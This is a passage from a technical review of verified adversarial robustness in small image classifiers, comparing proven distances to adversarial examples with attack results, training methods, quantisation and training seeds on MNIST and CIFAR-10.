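One reason to expect such a surplus is that each of these networks misclassifies some images. The logit margin therefore presumably ranges without gaps from positive to negative, so a few correctly classified images will have margins barely above zero and tiny radii. In the log-normal example, only about 2 images in 100,000 have a radius below 0.005, yet five of the 12 networks had at least one such image among fewer than 100 test images.

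Why the rest of the distribution looks roughly log-normal is unknown. Bosman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a possible link to gradients, which Chmiel and colleagues (2021) had found to be nearly log-normal in normally trained networks. Under the linear formula from the previous section, the radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, so the explanation would have to show why that ratio is log-normal from one image to the next. Chmiel and colleagues described variation among the many gradient values inside a network during training, not variation between images.

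The log-normal pattern does not hold well for convolutional networks. With standard training, convSmall and convMedG failed the test on both training and test images. This result is less certain because some proofs were unfinished and gave only lower and upper bounds on the radii, and the two sets of bounds had significantly different distributions. The test was impossible for several colour-image networks because many of their proven radii were zero, which a log-normal quantity can't be. Most adversarially trained networks did not fit the pattern either.

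### Are training images more robust than test images?

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training images and new images in their distance to adversarial examples for any of the 12 networks, even though training adjusts a network to its training images. They concluded that the radii of training images are enough to judge a network's overall robustness.

The samples were too small to support much of that. When the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares samples of n and m images, the gap between their cumulative curves must exceed about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) to be significant. With 95 images in each sample, that is 20 percentage points. A gap of 15 points, with 50% of training images and only 35% of test images withstanding a change of 0.04, would not be significant. In the log-normal example, every test radius would have to be about 22% smaller than its training counterpart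 for the gap to reach 20 points.

Judging by the means, there may be a smaller difference between training and test images. The mean radius was larger on training images for ten of the 12 networks and equal for the other two. On average it was 0.059 on training images and 0.055 on test images, a difference of about 7%. The agreement among networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all evaluated on the same 200 images, and the 100 test images may just happen to be harder. Using the higher test means in the article's second table would also erase the gap for nn and relu_4_1024. For the five networks with 400 extra training images, including those images reduces the average gap between training and test means from about 0.005 to 0.003.

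The 2024 study had up to 1,000 images on each side, which lowers the limit to about 6 points. In the log-normal example, a 7% difference in radii would roughly reach that limit. This time, one of the three networks, net, showed a significant difference between training and test radii, while relu_4_1024 and net_256x4 did not. Bosman and colleagues also compared training and test images separately for each digit and found seven significant differences in 30 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two. These comparisons also share images across networks, so the seven differences are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

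Leaving out misclassified images understates the difference between training and test radii. In the 2024 samples, net misclassified 4 of 1,000 training images and 25 of 1,000 test images. Counting those images as having a radius of zero would make its test radii look even worse.

Training images therefore give a reasonable, though probably slightly optimistic, first estimate of a network's radii. The data don't establish that the two distributions are the same.

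### A summary based on the fragile images

Full distributions are awkward to compare, and the mean is a poor guide to the images most at risk. In *Robustness Margin* (2025), Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed a single number based on an acceptable failure rate instead of a chosen radius. If the user accepts failure on 5% of correctly classified images, the robustness margin is the 5th percentile of those images' distances, which is 0.018 in the log-normal example. It is unrelated to the logit margin. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers already know how to set an acceptable failure rate, whereas choosing a radius takes expertise in verification.

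There are two ways to estimate the 5% margin, the radius that 5% of images fall below, with a confidence interval. The first makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of radii. Among 100 images, the number with radii below the true margin follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. That number is between 2 and 10 with a probability of about 95%, so the true margin lies between the 2nd and 11th smallest radii with that confidence. The second method assumes that the radii are log-normal. It estimates the margin as e^(a − 1.645s), where a and s are the mean and standard deviation of the radii's logarithms, and puts an interval around that estimate. It needs fewer images because it uses all the radii instead of just the smallest few.

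Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024 by drawing repeated samples from about 1,000 measured radii per network. The log-normal method needed around 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the assumption-free method needed at least 200. With too few images, both methods usually gave overlapping intervals rather than picking the wrong network, although the assumption-free method became unreliable below 20 images. Halving the sample saves a lot of computation, because measuring the roughly 1,000 test images in Kielhöfer's thesis took between 4,000 and 11,000 hours of computation per network.

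The thesis also gives 95% intervals for the 5% margin from the full samples: 0.009 to 0.017 for net, 0.007 to 0.015 for relu_4_1024, and 0.017 to 0.025 for net_256x4. By this measure net_256x4 is the most robust of the three, but the text of the 2025 paper ranks it least robust for the same networks and failure rate. The thesis is more believable on this point because its ranking follows from its printed intervals, and because net_256x4 also had the highest minimum test radius of the three in the study of the 12 networks.

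The new measure still allows ranking reversals. At a failure rate of 5%, net and relu_4_1024 are about equal, but at 50% relu_4_1024 is clearly ahead, because most of its images withstand a change of 0.04 and most of net's do not. The user's choice of failure rate can therefore decide which network ranks higher, though a failure rate may be easier to justify than a radius.

The log-normal method has another risk. It infers the low end of the distribution from all the radii, but the radii for relu_4_1024 depart from a log-normal at the low end. Kielhöfer and colleagues report that the method's intervals consistently overlapped the reference value, but they checked this by pooling the range of 1,000 intervals, and a moderately biased method could also pass that check. They tested three networks and call for the same experiments on a larger set.

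## Does robustness depend on the input, the architecture or the training run?

The input, the architecture and the training run all affect robustness, but the available measurements only partly separate their effects. Among the 12 fully connected MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues measured, robustness varies at least as much between images as between networks. The mean radius on training images has a standard deviation of about 0.015 across networks. Within a single network, the standard deviation across images is 0.015 to 0.038 in the five networks with published figures. Much of the variation between images is specific to one network, so an image that resists attack on one network may be fragile on another.

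### How far networks agree about images

A rank correlation measures how similarly two networks order the same images from most fragile to most robust, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. Suppose five images are numbered from 1, the most fragile, to 5, the most robust, on one network. If images 1 to 5 rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a second network, only neighbours have swapped places, and the correlation is 0.8. If they rank 4, 1, 2, 5 and 3, the most fragile image on the first network is the second most robust on the other, and the correlation is 0.2. The correlation depends only on the order, so it doesn't change if one network has larger radii throughout.

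Bosman and colleagues calculated this correlation for all 66 pairs of networks, using only the images that both networks classified correctly. The average was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. If the radii are related like two correlated bell curves, a correlation of 0.55 means that, of two images picked at random, the same one has the larger radius in both networks about 69% of the time. For a correlation of 0.39, the figure is about 63%, and with no correlation it would be 50%.

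The networks relu_6_100 and relu_6_200 have the highest correlation of any pair on training images, at 0.82. Both have six layers, with 100 units per hidden layer in the first network and 200 in the second. They would agree on about 81% of such comparisons, and their mean radii are almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.067. On test images their correlation drops to 0.68.

The lowest correlation on training images, 0.18, is between net and relu_4_1024, the two networks whose ranking flipped between a radius of 0.012 and one of 0.04. They would agree on which of two images is more robust only 56% of the time. Two unrelated rankings of about 90 images, the number these networks share, often have a correlation anywhere between -0.2 and 0.2, so the two networks' orderings may be unrelated. On test images their correlation is 0.13.

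Bosman and colleagues suggest that networks agree less on test images because training gives them similar robustness on the images they were trained on. This is plausible, since all 12 networks adjusted their boundaries to the same training images. The correlation is lower on test images for 61 of the 66 pairs of networks, but all the pairs share the same 200 images, so a second batch of images would be better evidence than the number of pairs.

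### Architecture or training?

Robustness values tend to correlate more strongly between similar networks. On training images, the average correlation is 0.71 among the six relu networks with 50 to 200 units per layer and 0.70 among the four networks with names starting in "net". Between the two groups, it is 0.54. Bosman and colleagues take this as a sign that an image's robustness depends partly on the architecture, and they mention that nn, which has a very different architecture, has low correlations.

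Bosman and colleagues' own list of network sizes offers evidence against an architectural explanation. It shows nn and net_256x2 with the same number of layers, about the same number of units and the same 269,000 parameters, so the two seem to share one architecture. Yet their correlation is only 0.41 on training images and 0.34 on test images, both below average. Their training clearly had different results, since nn is far less accurate. The high correlations within each group could likewise come from a shared training recipe as much as from similar layers. Bosman and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might not hold for networks trained in different ways.

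The number of parameters is a poor predictor of a network's mean test radius. The network relu_4_1024 has 2.9 million parameters, nine times as many as relu_6_200, but their mean radii are almost the same. The convolutional network convSmall and the fully connected relu_3_100 each have about 89,000 parameters, but convSmall's mean radius is more than twice as large. Size can't explain why the convolutional networks did better. Their shared filters might explain it, but different people trained these networks with different settings, and the comparison includes only one training run per network.

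### Same image, different mistake

The nearest wrong class for an image also varies between networks. Bosman and colleagues report that the adversarial examples their verifier found for the same image can fall into different classes on different networks, though they don't give counts. For example, a 7 might be closest to a 9 on one network and to a 3 on another. Since the searches stopped within about 0.002 of the exact radius in most cases, these examples should usually show the nearest wrong class.

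This does not conflict with the well-known finding that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an altered image made to fool one network often fools others too. Transfer concerns one altered image, while the correlations concern distances. Bosman and colleagues, who cite Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) for transfer, also regard their correlations as a separate matter.

In the linear model from earlier sections, two networks can have the same radius on an image even though the nearest adversarial example for one doesn't fool the other. Suppose that both networks have a radius of 0.051, as in the earlier example, and are equally steep at every pixel, but that their slopes have the same sign at only 60% of the pixels. A change designed for the first network then lowers the second network's margin at 60% of the pixels and raises it at the other 40%. Only a fifth of the effect is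 left, so the change must grow to 0.255 before it fools the second network. Two networks can also have different radii on an image and still share an adversarial example. If the radius is 0.03 on one network and 0.08 on the other, a single adversarial example at 0.1 can fool both.

### Ten training runs of one network

To isolate the effect of the training run, we need copies of one architecture that differ only in the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and other random choices in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, trained ten such copies of ResNet4, a small convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, on each of two datasets: MNIST and a set of images of the surface of Mars, which the network sorts by whether they show frost. Training ended once a network reached a set test accuracy, so the copies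 were almost equally accurate. On MNIST, their average accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points.

They ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the yearly competition from 2021 to 2025, on 100 images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table shows how many images the verifier proved safe, averaged over the ten networks, for some of the radii they tested.

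| Dataset | Radius | Mean number proven, out of 100 | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

A standard deviation of 28.9 is as large as it would be if each network's count were a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely.

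These counts are lower bounds on robust accuracy, because they include only proofs that finished in time. Le and Cao don't report how many of the other images timed out and how many had an adversarial example. On MNIST, timeouts probably account for most of the failures. The average count falls from 82 to 22 as the radius grows from 0.006 to 0.008. But net and relu_4_1024 withstand changes of 0.012 on more than 90% of the images they classify correctly, and the two normally trained convolutional networks have mean radii above 0.12. If the ResNet4 copies are similarly robust, nearly all their images are safe at 0.008 and the verifier couldn't prove it. The spread would then mostly reflect how hard the network from each seed is to verify, and the exact radii could vary much less.

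The choice of radius also matters. Around 0.007, the average count drops by about 30 for every 0.001 added to the radius. A difference between seeds of only 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, in the radius where proofs begin to fail would therefore produce a spread of about 29 images.

But papers on certified robustness usually report this kind of count, so the spread is a problem for them whatever its cause. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points for each network, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of 41 points, even if the same method produced both. Comparing the averages of two groups of ten networks still leaves a standard deviation of 13 points. Le and Cao compared their spreads with improvements of up to 9.85 points claimed in 11 papers, none of which gave an uncertainty estimate. The MNIST spread was significantly larger than all of these improvements, and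 the widest Mars spread, 11.8 points, was significantly larger than all but one.

This doesn't prove that the improvements were luck. Le and Cao's networks had standard training, while many of the surveyed papers build or train networks to make proofs easy, and the seed may matter far less for those networks. But nobody can tell from single networks, so the request for several seeds and an error estimate is reasonable.

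On MNIST, seeds that did well on one test set also tended to do well on a second, and the counts on the two sets had a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars networks, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, at a radius of 0.0006. The small sample may be one reason. With 100 images and a success rate of 62%, chance alone can add a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, and the total spread at that radius was 5.9 points. The Mars networks may be too similar to distinguish with 100 images.

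The January 2026 version of the paper was about pruning, which removes the smallest weights and then retrains the network. It reported that removing 40% to 50% of the convolutional weights worked best for MNIST, and 70% to 80% for the Mars images. The MNIST optimum is well within the noise. At a radius of 0.007, networks with 40% of these weights removed averaged 59.7 proofs, against 54.3 without pruning. The standard error of that difference is about 12.5 if we treat the two groups as independent. Removing 80% had a clearer effect on MNIST, cutting the average to 16.6, though even that may be because the proofs became harder rather than because adversarial examples were closer.

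### What happens when bits are removed?

Phones and small devices often run networks on integer arithmetic with few bits, which saves memory and energy. Converting a network to this form is called quantisation. With F fractional bits, the network stores each value as a multiple of 1/2^F and cuts off any remainder after each layer's sums.

A network can lose robustness when one bit is removed and regain it when another is. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) with a tiny network that is robust at a certain input with one or three fractional bits but not with two. Rounding alone can cause this. The value 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one fractional bit, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three. If a network gives the right answer only while that value is above 0.3, it fails with two bits and succeeds with one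 or three.

They also checked a real classifier, an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits in total and used a complete method that models the whole-number arithmetic exactly. The permitted change was only one grey level for the first 200 test images and two for the next 100. Each check had a 16-hour limit, and they excluded the 56 images that timed out in at least one version, which left 244. If the excluded images were unusually robust or fragile, the results are somewhat biased.

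| Bits | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images classified correctly but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 9 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 13 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 8 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 7 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 10 |
| Real-valued network | 94.7% | 91.4% | 8 |

The last column is accuracy minus robust accuracy, converted into a number of images. This subtraction is valid only if robust accuracy counts misclassified images as failures, as Giacobbe and colleagues appear to do. Robust accuracy falls by more than 20 points between 10 and 6 bits, but nearly all of that drop comes from the fall in ordinary accuracy. At each bit width, a change of one or two grey levels can flip between 7 and 13 correctly classified images, with no trend. At these small radii, there is no sign that quantisation made the remaining correct answers more fragile.

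The affected images changed from version to version. Some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8. A robustness proof for the real-valued network therefore doesn't carry over to its quantised copy. At 9 and 10 bits, the real-valued result was wrong for 2 of the 244 images. At 6 bits it was wrong for 28%, including 61 images that were robust on the real-valued network but not on the quantised one. The 6-bit network must have misclassified at least 52 of those 61 even before any perturbation, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught most of the errors.

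Architecture again seems to matter more than precision. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 units, and its 6-bit version was robust on 99% of the images tested. Every check timed out at 7 bits and above.

Checks of quantised networks are also slow for a theoretical reason. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that exact verification of these networks is PSPACE-hard when the property to check is written in terms of bits. That makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and most researchers believe that some of those problems are much harder than NP-complete ones. Rounding turns the straight pieces of a ReLU network into many small steps, so a verifier can no longer treat them as linear functions.

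### Networks with one-bit weights

A binarised network has weights of only −1 or 1 and units that output 0 or 1. Each unit counts inputs and compares the count with a threshold, an operation that a solver for true-or-false formulas can handle directly. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an exact translation of these networks into such formulas. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made the approach fast enough for convolutional networks by changing the solver and the training. The new training also set many weights to zero. Jia and Rinard checked small and large networks without any timeouts and compared them with real-valued networks of the same architectures, using figures from Xiao and colleagues. All the networks had been trained for robustness in some way.

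| Dataset and radius | Size | Binarised, robust accuracy | Real-valued, proven | Real-valued, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 91.7% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 66.4% | 80.7% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 77.6% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 26.1% | 45.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 30.5% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
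| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 18.9% | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 22.6% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The binarised network is behind in six of the eight comparisons, by as much as 20 points, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the results comparable in most cases. It is ahead in the other two, but enough images timed out that their results could reverse the order. If every unfinished image were robust, the large real-valued networks would reach 83.7% on MNIST and 25.2% on CIFAR-10.

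Lower ordinary accuracy again explains part of the gap. The small binarised network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classifies only 46.6% of unchanged images correctly, against 61.1% for its real-valued counterpart. But a gap remains among correctly classified images, of which 56% are robust on the binarised network and at least 75% on the real-valued one. At 8/255 the large binarised network does better than its real-valued counterpart by this measure, with 64% robust against at most 59%. Each entry is a single network, so differences of a few points may be due to the seed.

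Rounded inputs complicate the comparison further. Jia and Rinard rounded pixel values to keep the formulas small, and for adversarially trained networks they could use steps twice the size of the permitted change. At a radius of 0.3 the steps are 0.6 wide, so a black pixel must brighten by 0.3 before its rounded value changes. Rounding therefore removes some of the attack before it reaches the binary weights, and the table can't separate the effect of rounding from that of the weights.

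Exact checks are particularly useful for networks with binary units, which have no useful gradient for an attack to follow. A gradient attack using one common substitute for the missing gradient left a large CIFAR-10 network with 22.8% accuracy at 8/255, but the exact figure was 11.1%.

The results on quantised and binarised networks date from 2020, and the newer radii don't cover such networks. Bosman and colleagues took one of their traffic-sign architectures from a competition benchmark of binarised networks but retrained it with ordinary weights.

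## Do gradient attacks find the nearest adversarial example?

On small networks, gradient attacks usually come close to the nearest adversarial example but don't find it. Depending on the dataset, a good single attack finds an example roughly 6% to 20% farther away than the nearest one on average, and a pool of different attacks finds one 2% to 4% farther away. On individual images the gap can exceed 50%. On five MNIST networks, projected gradient descent missed 11% to 43% of the images that had an adversarial example within a fixed radius.

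### The first comparison with proven distances

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which dates from 2017, looks for an altered image x′ that makes

d(x, x′) + c · max( highest score of any other class at x′ − score of the target class at x′, 0 )

as small as possible. The first term is the distance from the original image x. The second is zero once the target class wins, and c sets how much it counts. Carlini and colleagues started their 90 searches from this attack's results, so each finished search shows how far the attack fell short.

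In the 38 searches that finished on the normally trained network, the gap averaged 11.6% case by case. It was also 11.6% on an adversarially trained copy of the network, and this second figure is more reliable because 81 of 90 searches finished. In L1, the gap on the adversarially trained network was 6.3% over 64 finished searches. The mean L1 distances, 6.44 and 6.36, differ by only about 1%, so the large relative gaps must have occurred mostly where the distances were short.

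In many individual cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, so the attack's change was 43% to 67% larger than necessary. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven nearest examples were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. An attack that did badly on an image for one target class often did badly for others too, so the 90 searches provide less information than 90 independent ones would, and an average from ten images could easily have come out a few points higher or lower.

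### How an attack gets stuck

Carlini and colleagues traced the most extreme cases to the first steps of the attack. For most target classes, the gradient initially led away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack settled in a local minimum, a point better than those around it but not the best overall. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help much, but after a small step towards the nearest adversarial example, the attack converged to it. This helps explain the failure but doesn't fix the attack, because they needed the verifier's answer to know which way to step.

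The two-pixel network from the first section shows how the gradient can mislead an attack. Its margin is

g = 1 + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and its exact radius at (0.5, 0.2) is 0.475. Only the first unit is on at that input, so g = 1 + x1 − x2, and the attack lowers g by darkening x1 and brightening x2. If it moves both pixels equally, it passes (0.4, 0.3), where g is 1.1, and arrives at (0.35, 0.35), where g is 1 and the first unit switches off. The second unit is still off, because x1 + x2 has stayed at 0.7 all the way and would have to exceed 1. With both units off, g is constant, the gradient is zero and the attack stalls.

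The nearest tie, at (0.975, 0.675), lies in the direction that brightens both pixels. At first g stays at 1.3 in that direction, so the initial slope doesn't show that g falls later. Once both pixels have risen by 0.15, the second unit switches on, and each further rise of 0.1 lowers g by 0.4. An attack that starts just past this point goes straight to the nearest tie.

Random starts work well in this example. Suppose the attack may change each pixel by up to 0.48 and starts at a random valid point within that range. It succeeds whenever x1 + x2 is above 1 at the start, which is true of a third of the starting points. The chance that ten random starts all fail is therefore less than 2%.

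With 784 pixels the odds can be far worse. Imagine a unit that weighs all pixels equally and switches on when every pixel brightens by 0.01, a total of 7.84. A random start that moves each pixel by up to 0.05 in either direction changes the total by only about 0.8, because most of the changes cancel. Switching the unit on would take a total almost ten times larger, which practically never happens by chance. This may be why random steps did so little for Carlini and colleagues. (In their cases the attack did find an adversarial example, just not the nearest one, whereas in the two-pixel network it finds nothing.)

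Carlini and colleagues rightly took their averages as support for the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks come close to the worst case. But the explanation for the bad cases undermines part of the original evidence for that conjecture, which was that attacks from random starts ended at similar losses. If random starts hardly ever activate the units that matter, the attacks can all end at similar losses while a much worse point exists nearby. The verifier's results suggest that such points aren't especially rare.

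An attack can avoid this problem by not following the gradient. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimised directly over the regions in which no unit changes state. Their attack improved on Carlini-Wagner in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

### What attacks miss at a fixed radius

Most evaluations count only the images for which an attack finds any adversarial example within a fixed radius. Tjeng and colleagues compared these counts for projected gradient descent with exact counts on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows the five cases in which their verifier determined, for every image, whether an adversarial example exists. The counts are calculated from their error rates and exclude images that each network misclassifies unmodified.

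| Network | Radius | Vulnerable images found by the attack | Vulnerable images in total | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 501 | 572 | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 222 | 249 | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 531 | 645 | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 1,130 | 1,439 | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 1,309 | 2,285 | 43% |

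The four convolutional networks have the same architecture, and each was trained at the radius shown. At a radius of 0.4, the attack gives an error rate of 39%, but the true rate is 49%.

Tjeng and colleagues sorted the images by exact radius and ran the attack from one random start per image. The attack nearly always succeeded when the exact radius was small, but its success rate fell steeply as the exact radius approached the permitted limit. At the same exact radius, it also tended to succeed less often on networks trained against larger changes.

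Their explanation uses the basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which the descent ends at an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is only just inside the permitted range, there is little room for a basin. In the two-pixel network, the descent succeeds from a third of the starting points at a limit of 0.48, just above the exact radius, and from half of them at 0.8. Tjeng and colleagues concluded from the steep decline that someone could train a network so that as many images as possible have exact radii just under the limit that testers use. The network would then look robust under attack without being robust.

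### Stronger attacks recover some of the misses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, attacked each image far more thoroughly. They used two variants of projected gradient descent, each with 500 random restarts of 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. Tjeng and colleagues had already tested two of the eight networks, both trained on CIFAR-10 with certified training, so we can compare those results directly.

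The attack of Tjeng and colleagues had found 909 vulnerable images on the smaller network at a radius of 2/255. The heavier attacks found 1,071, and verifiers proved all the other correctly classified images safe, so the heavier attacks missed none. On the larger network, at 8/255, the heavier attacks raised the count from 359 to 463, with one image undecided. On these two networks, the earlier attack missed images more because it was weak than because of any limit on what attacks can do.

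The other six networks were adversarially trained. For many of their images, no attack found an adversarial example, but robustness could not be proved either. Zhang and colleagues then tried their own verifier-based attack on those images. The table gives the results out of 10,000 test images per network.

| Network | Radius | Vulnerable images found by the standard attacks | Images left undecided | Of these, broken by the new attack |
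|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST, B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |

The new attack uses branch and bound to search over the on and off states of the ReLUs instead of over pixel values. At each step, a verifier normally splits the subproblem with the worst bound, which makes the search wide and shallow. At each stage, the attack keeps only a limited number of subproblems that seem likely to contain an adversarial example, and it searches deep because an adversarial example determines the state of every ReLU.

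It also uses near misses, the altered images that ordinary attacks brought close to the boundary but not over it. For a promising near miss, it frees the units whose states differ most across the near misses, keeps the rest fixed, and gives the much smaller problem to an exact solver. This local search mattered most on network B, where the deep search broke only 6 images without it and 31 with it. A further refinement added one more. In the two-pixel network, the same method would start from the stalled point (0.35, 0.35) and let the solver choose the units' states again. With both units on, the solver would find the adversarial examples that small changes to the pixels had not revealed.

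Zhang and colleagues ran six more conventional attacks on the undecided images. The best of them, a random search called Square Attack, broke 4 of the 47 images on network A, 3 of the 616 on B, and none on the other four.

Across all six networks, the standard attacks found 13,430 vulnerable images and missed at least 88. If every undecided image were vulnerable, they would have missed 3,200. The attacks missed between 0.7% and 19% of the vulnerable images, which is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion. On network A the range is only 1.3% to 2.9%, so a very thorough attack comes close to the true robust accuracy, at least on that network.

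### Seven attacks measured against exact radii

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared distances on a much larger scale than the 2017 study. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, with 1,900 to 80,000 weights each. A third had standard training, a third had adversarial training, and a third had adversarial training with extra terms that make proofs easier. They ran seven attacks on each of 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, and computed the exact radius with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The table shows how far the mean attack distance exceeded the mean exact radius, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

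| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (repeated gradient steps) | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge (moves along the decision boundary) | 18.5% | 509% |
| Deepfool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient (a single step direction) | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Closest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

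No single attack is best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deepfool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves to where the boundary would be under that approximation. It is the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but only fifth on MNIST, perhaps because a linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distances to the boundary for CIFAR-10's colour images.

The fast gradient attack also tests the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. It moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the gradient at the original image. In an exactly linear two-class network, this would lead straight to the nearest adversarial example. On the real networks, the attack typically has to go 44% farther than the nearest adversarial example on MNIST and 32% farther on CIFAR-10. Some of that excess arises because the networks have ten classes, so the gradient mixes the effects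 of nine alternatives. The linear explanation therefore does well for its simplicity, but an error of up to a factor of about 1.5 in the typical distance makes it a poor way to measure robustness.

More computation doesn't guarantee a better attack. Marro and Lombardi also ran all seven attacks with faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, and the pool's overshoot hardly changed, at 4.7% for MNIST and 2.0% for CIFAR-10. The Brendel-Bethge attack's overshoot on CIFAR-10 fell from 509% to 51%. Using a variety of attacks matters more than computation. Three other attacks do better than Brendel-Bethge on their own, but removing it from the slower MNIST pool raises the overshoot from 4.1% to 6.8%, so it must succeed on images where the others do badly.

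These averages exclude images for which the verifier didn't finish, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. For one normally trained CIFAR-10 network, 44% are missing. If the missing images tend to have larger radii and attacks do worse on them, the true overshoot is somewhat higher.

### Averages and single images

An overshoot of this size hardly matters for an average. It would turn a mean radius of 0.055 into about 0.057, and measuring only 100 images can easily cause an error that large by chance. Comparisons between networks need more care, because the pool's overshoot ranged from 0.3% on one network to 8.8% on another. If two networks differ by only 5% in mean attack distance, ranking them by exact radius could reverse their order.

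Estimating the exact radius of a single image from an attack is harder. Marro and Lombardi argue that even a large overshoot would be harmless if it were predictable, because we could correct for it. They fitted a straight line from attack distance to exact radius, and on average it explained 99.2% of the variance on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. The error can still be large relative to the radius of a fragile image. Suppose the radii have a standard deviation of half their mean, as on some of the MNIST networks in earlier sections. With 99.2% of the variance explained, the typical error after correction is about 4.5% of the mean radius. For an image whose radius is a fifth of the mean, that would be more than 20% of its own radius.

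They also report that the pool came within 1/255 of the exact radius on 98% of CIFAR-10 images. But the radius can be as small as 1/255 or 2/255, so an error of up to 1/255 can be large relative to it.

Their most useful result for single images is a cautious version of the correction, with the line fitted so that the exact radius should fall below it for only 1% of images. They tested it on images they hadn't used for the fit. With the slower attack settings, the exact radius fell below the line for 0.9% to 1.2% of images on all 18 networks. With the faster settings, that share reached 4.1% on one network.

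This gives an estimate with a known failure rate, which may be enough for deciding which images to check with a proof that takes much more computation. But the fit requires exact radii for many images on the same network, and those are unavailable for most large networks. The failure rate also holds only for images drawn from the same source as those used in the fit. An attacker can choose the images, and would benefit from choosing ones for which the estimate is too high.

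## Does adversarial training really push adversarial examples away?

On small MNIST networks, adversarial training makes the proven distances to adversarial examples roughly three to ten times as large, though a few images remain almost as vulnerable as before and accuracy can drop a lot. On most convolutional and colour-image networks, so many proofs fail that we can't tell how much the training helps.

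Before anyone had exact distances, there was good reason to doubt that adversarial training pushes adversarial examples away. A network might learn only to make the training attack fail, while the adversarial examples stay where they were. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had only made attacks fail in this way.

Marro and Lombardi give a theoretical reason for caution. Finding one change that fools a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem. Training the network to be robust, even at a single image, requires finding weights for which every permitted change fails. They proved that this second problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most researchers believe such problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. The proof covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how an ordinary training run will turn out.

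### The first proof that it works

Carlini and colleagues retrained their small MNIST network with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues and repeated the 90 searches on the retrained network. In the 35 cases where the search finished on both networks, the mean targeted radius rose from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 grey levels to 42. They call this a 423% improvement, but 0.165 is 423% of 0.039, so the increase is 323%. Their abstract correctly gives a factor of 4.2.

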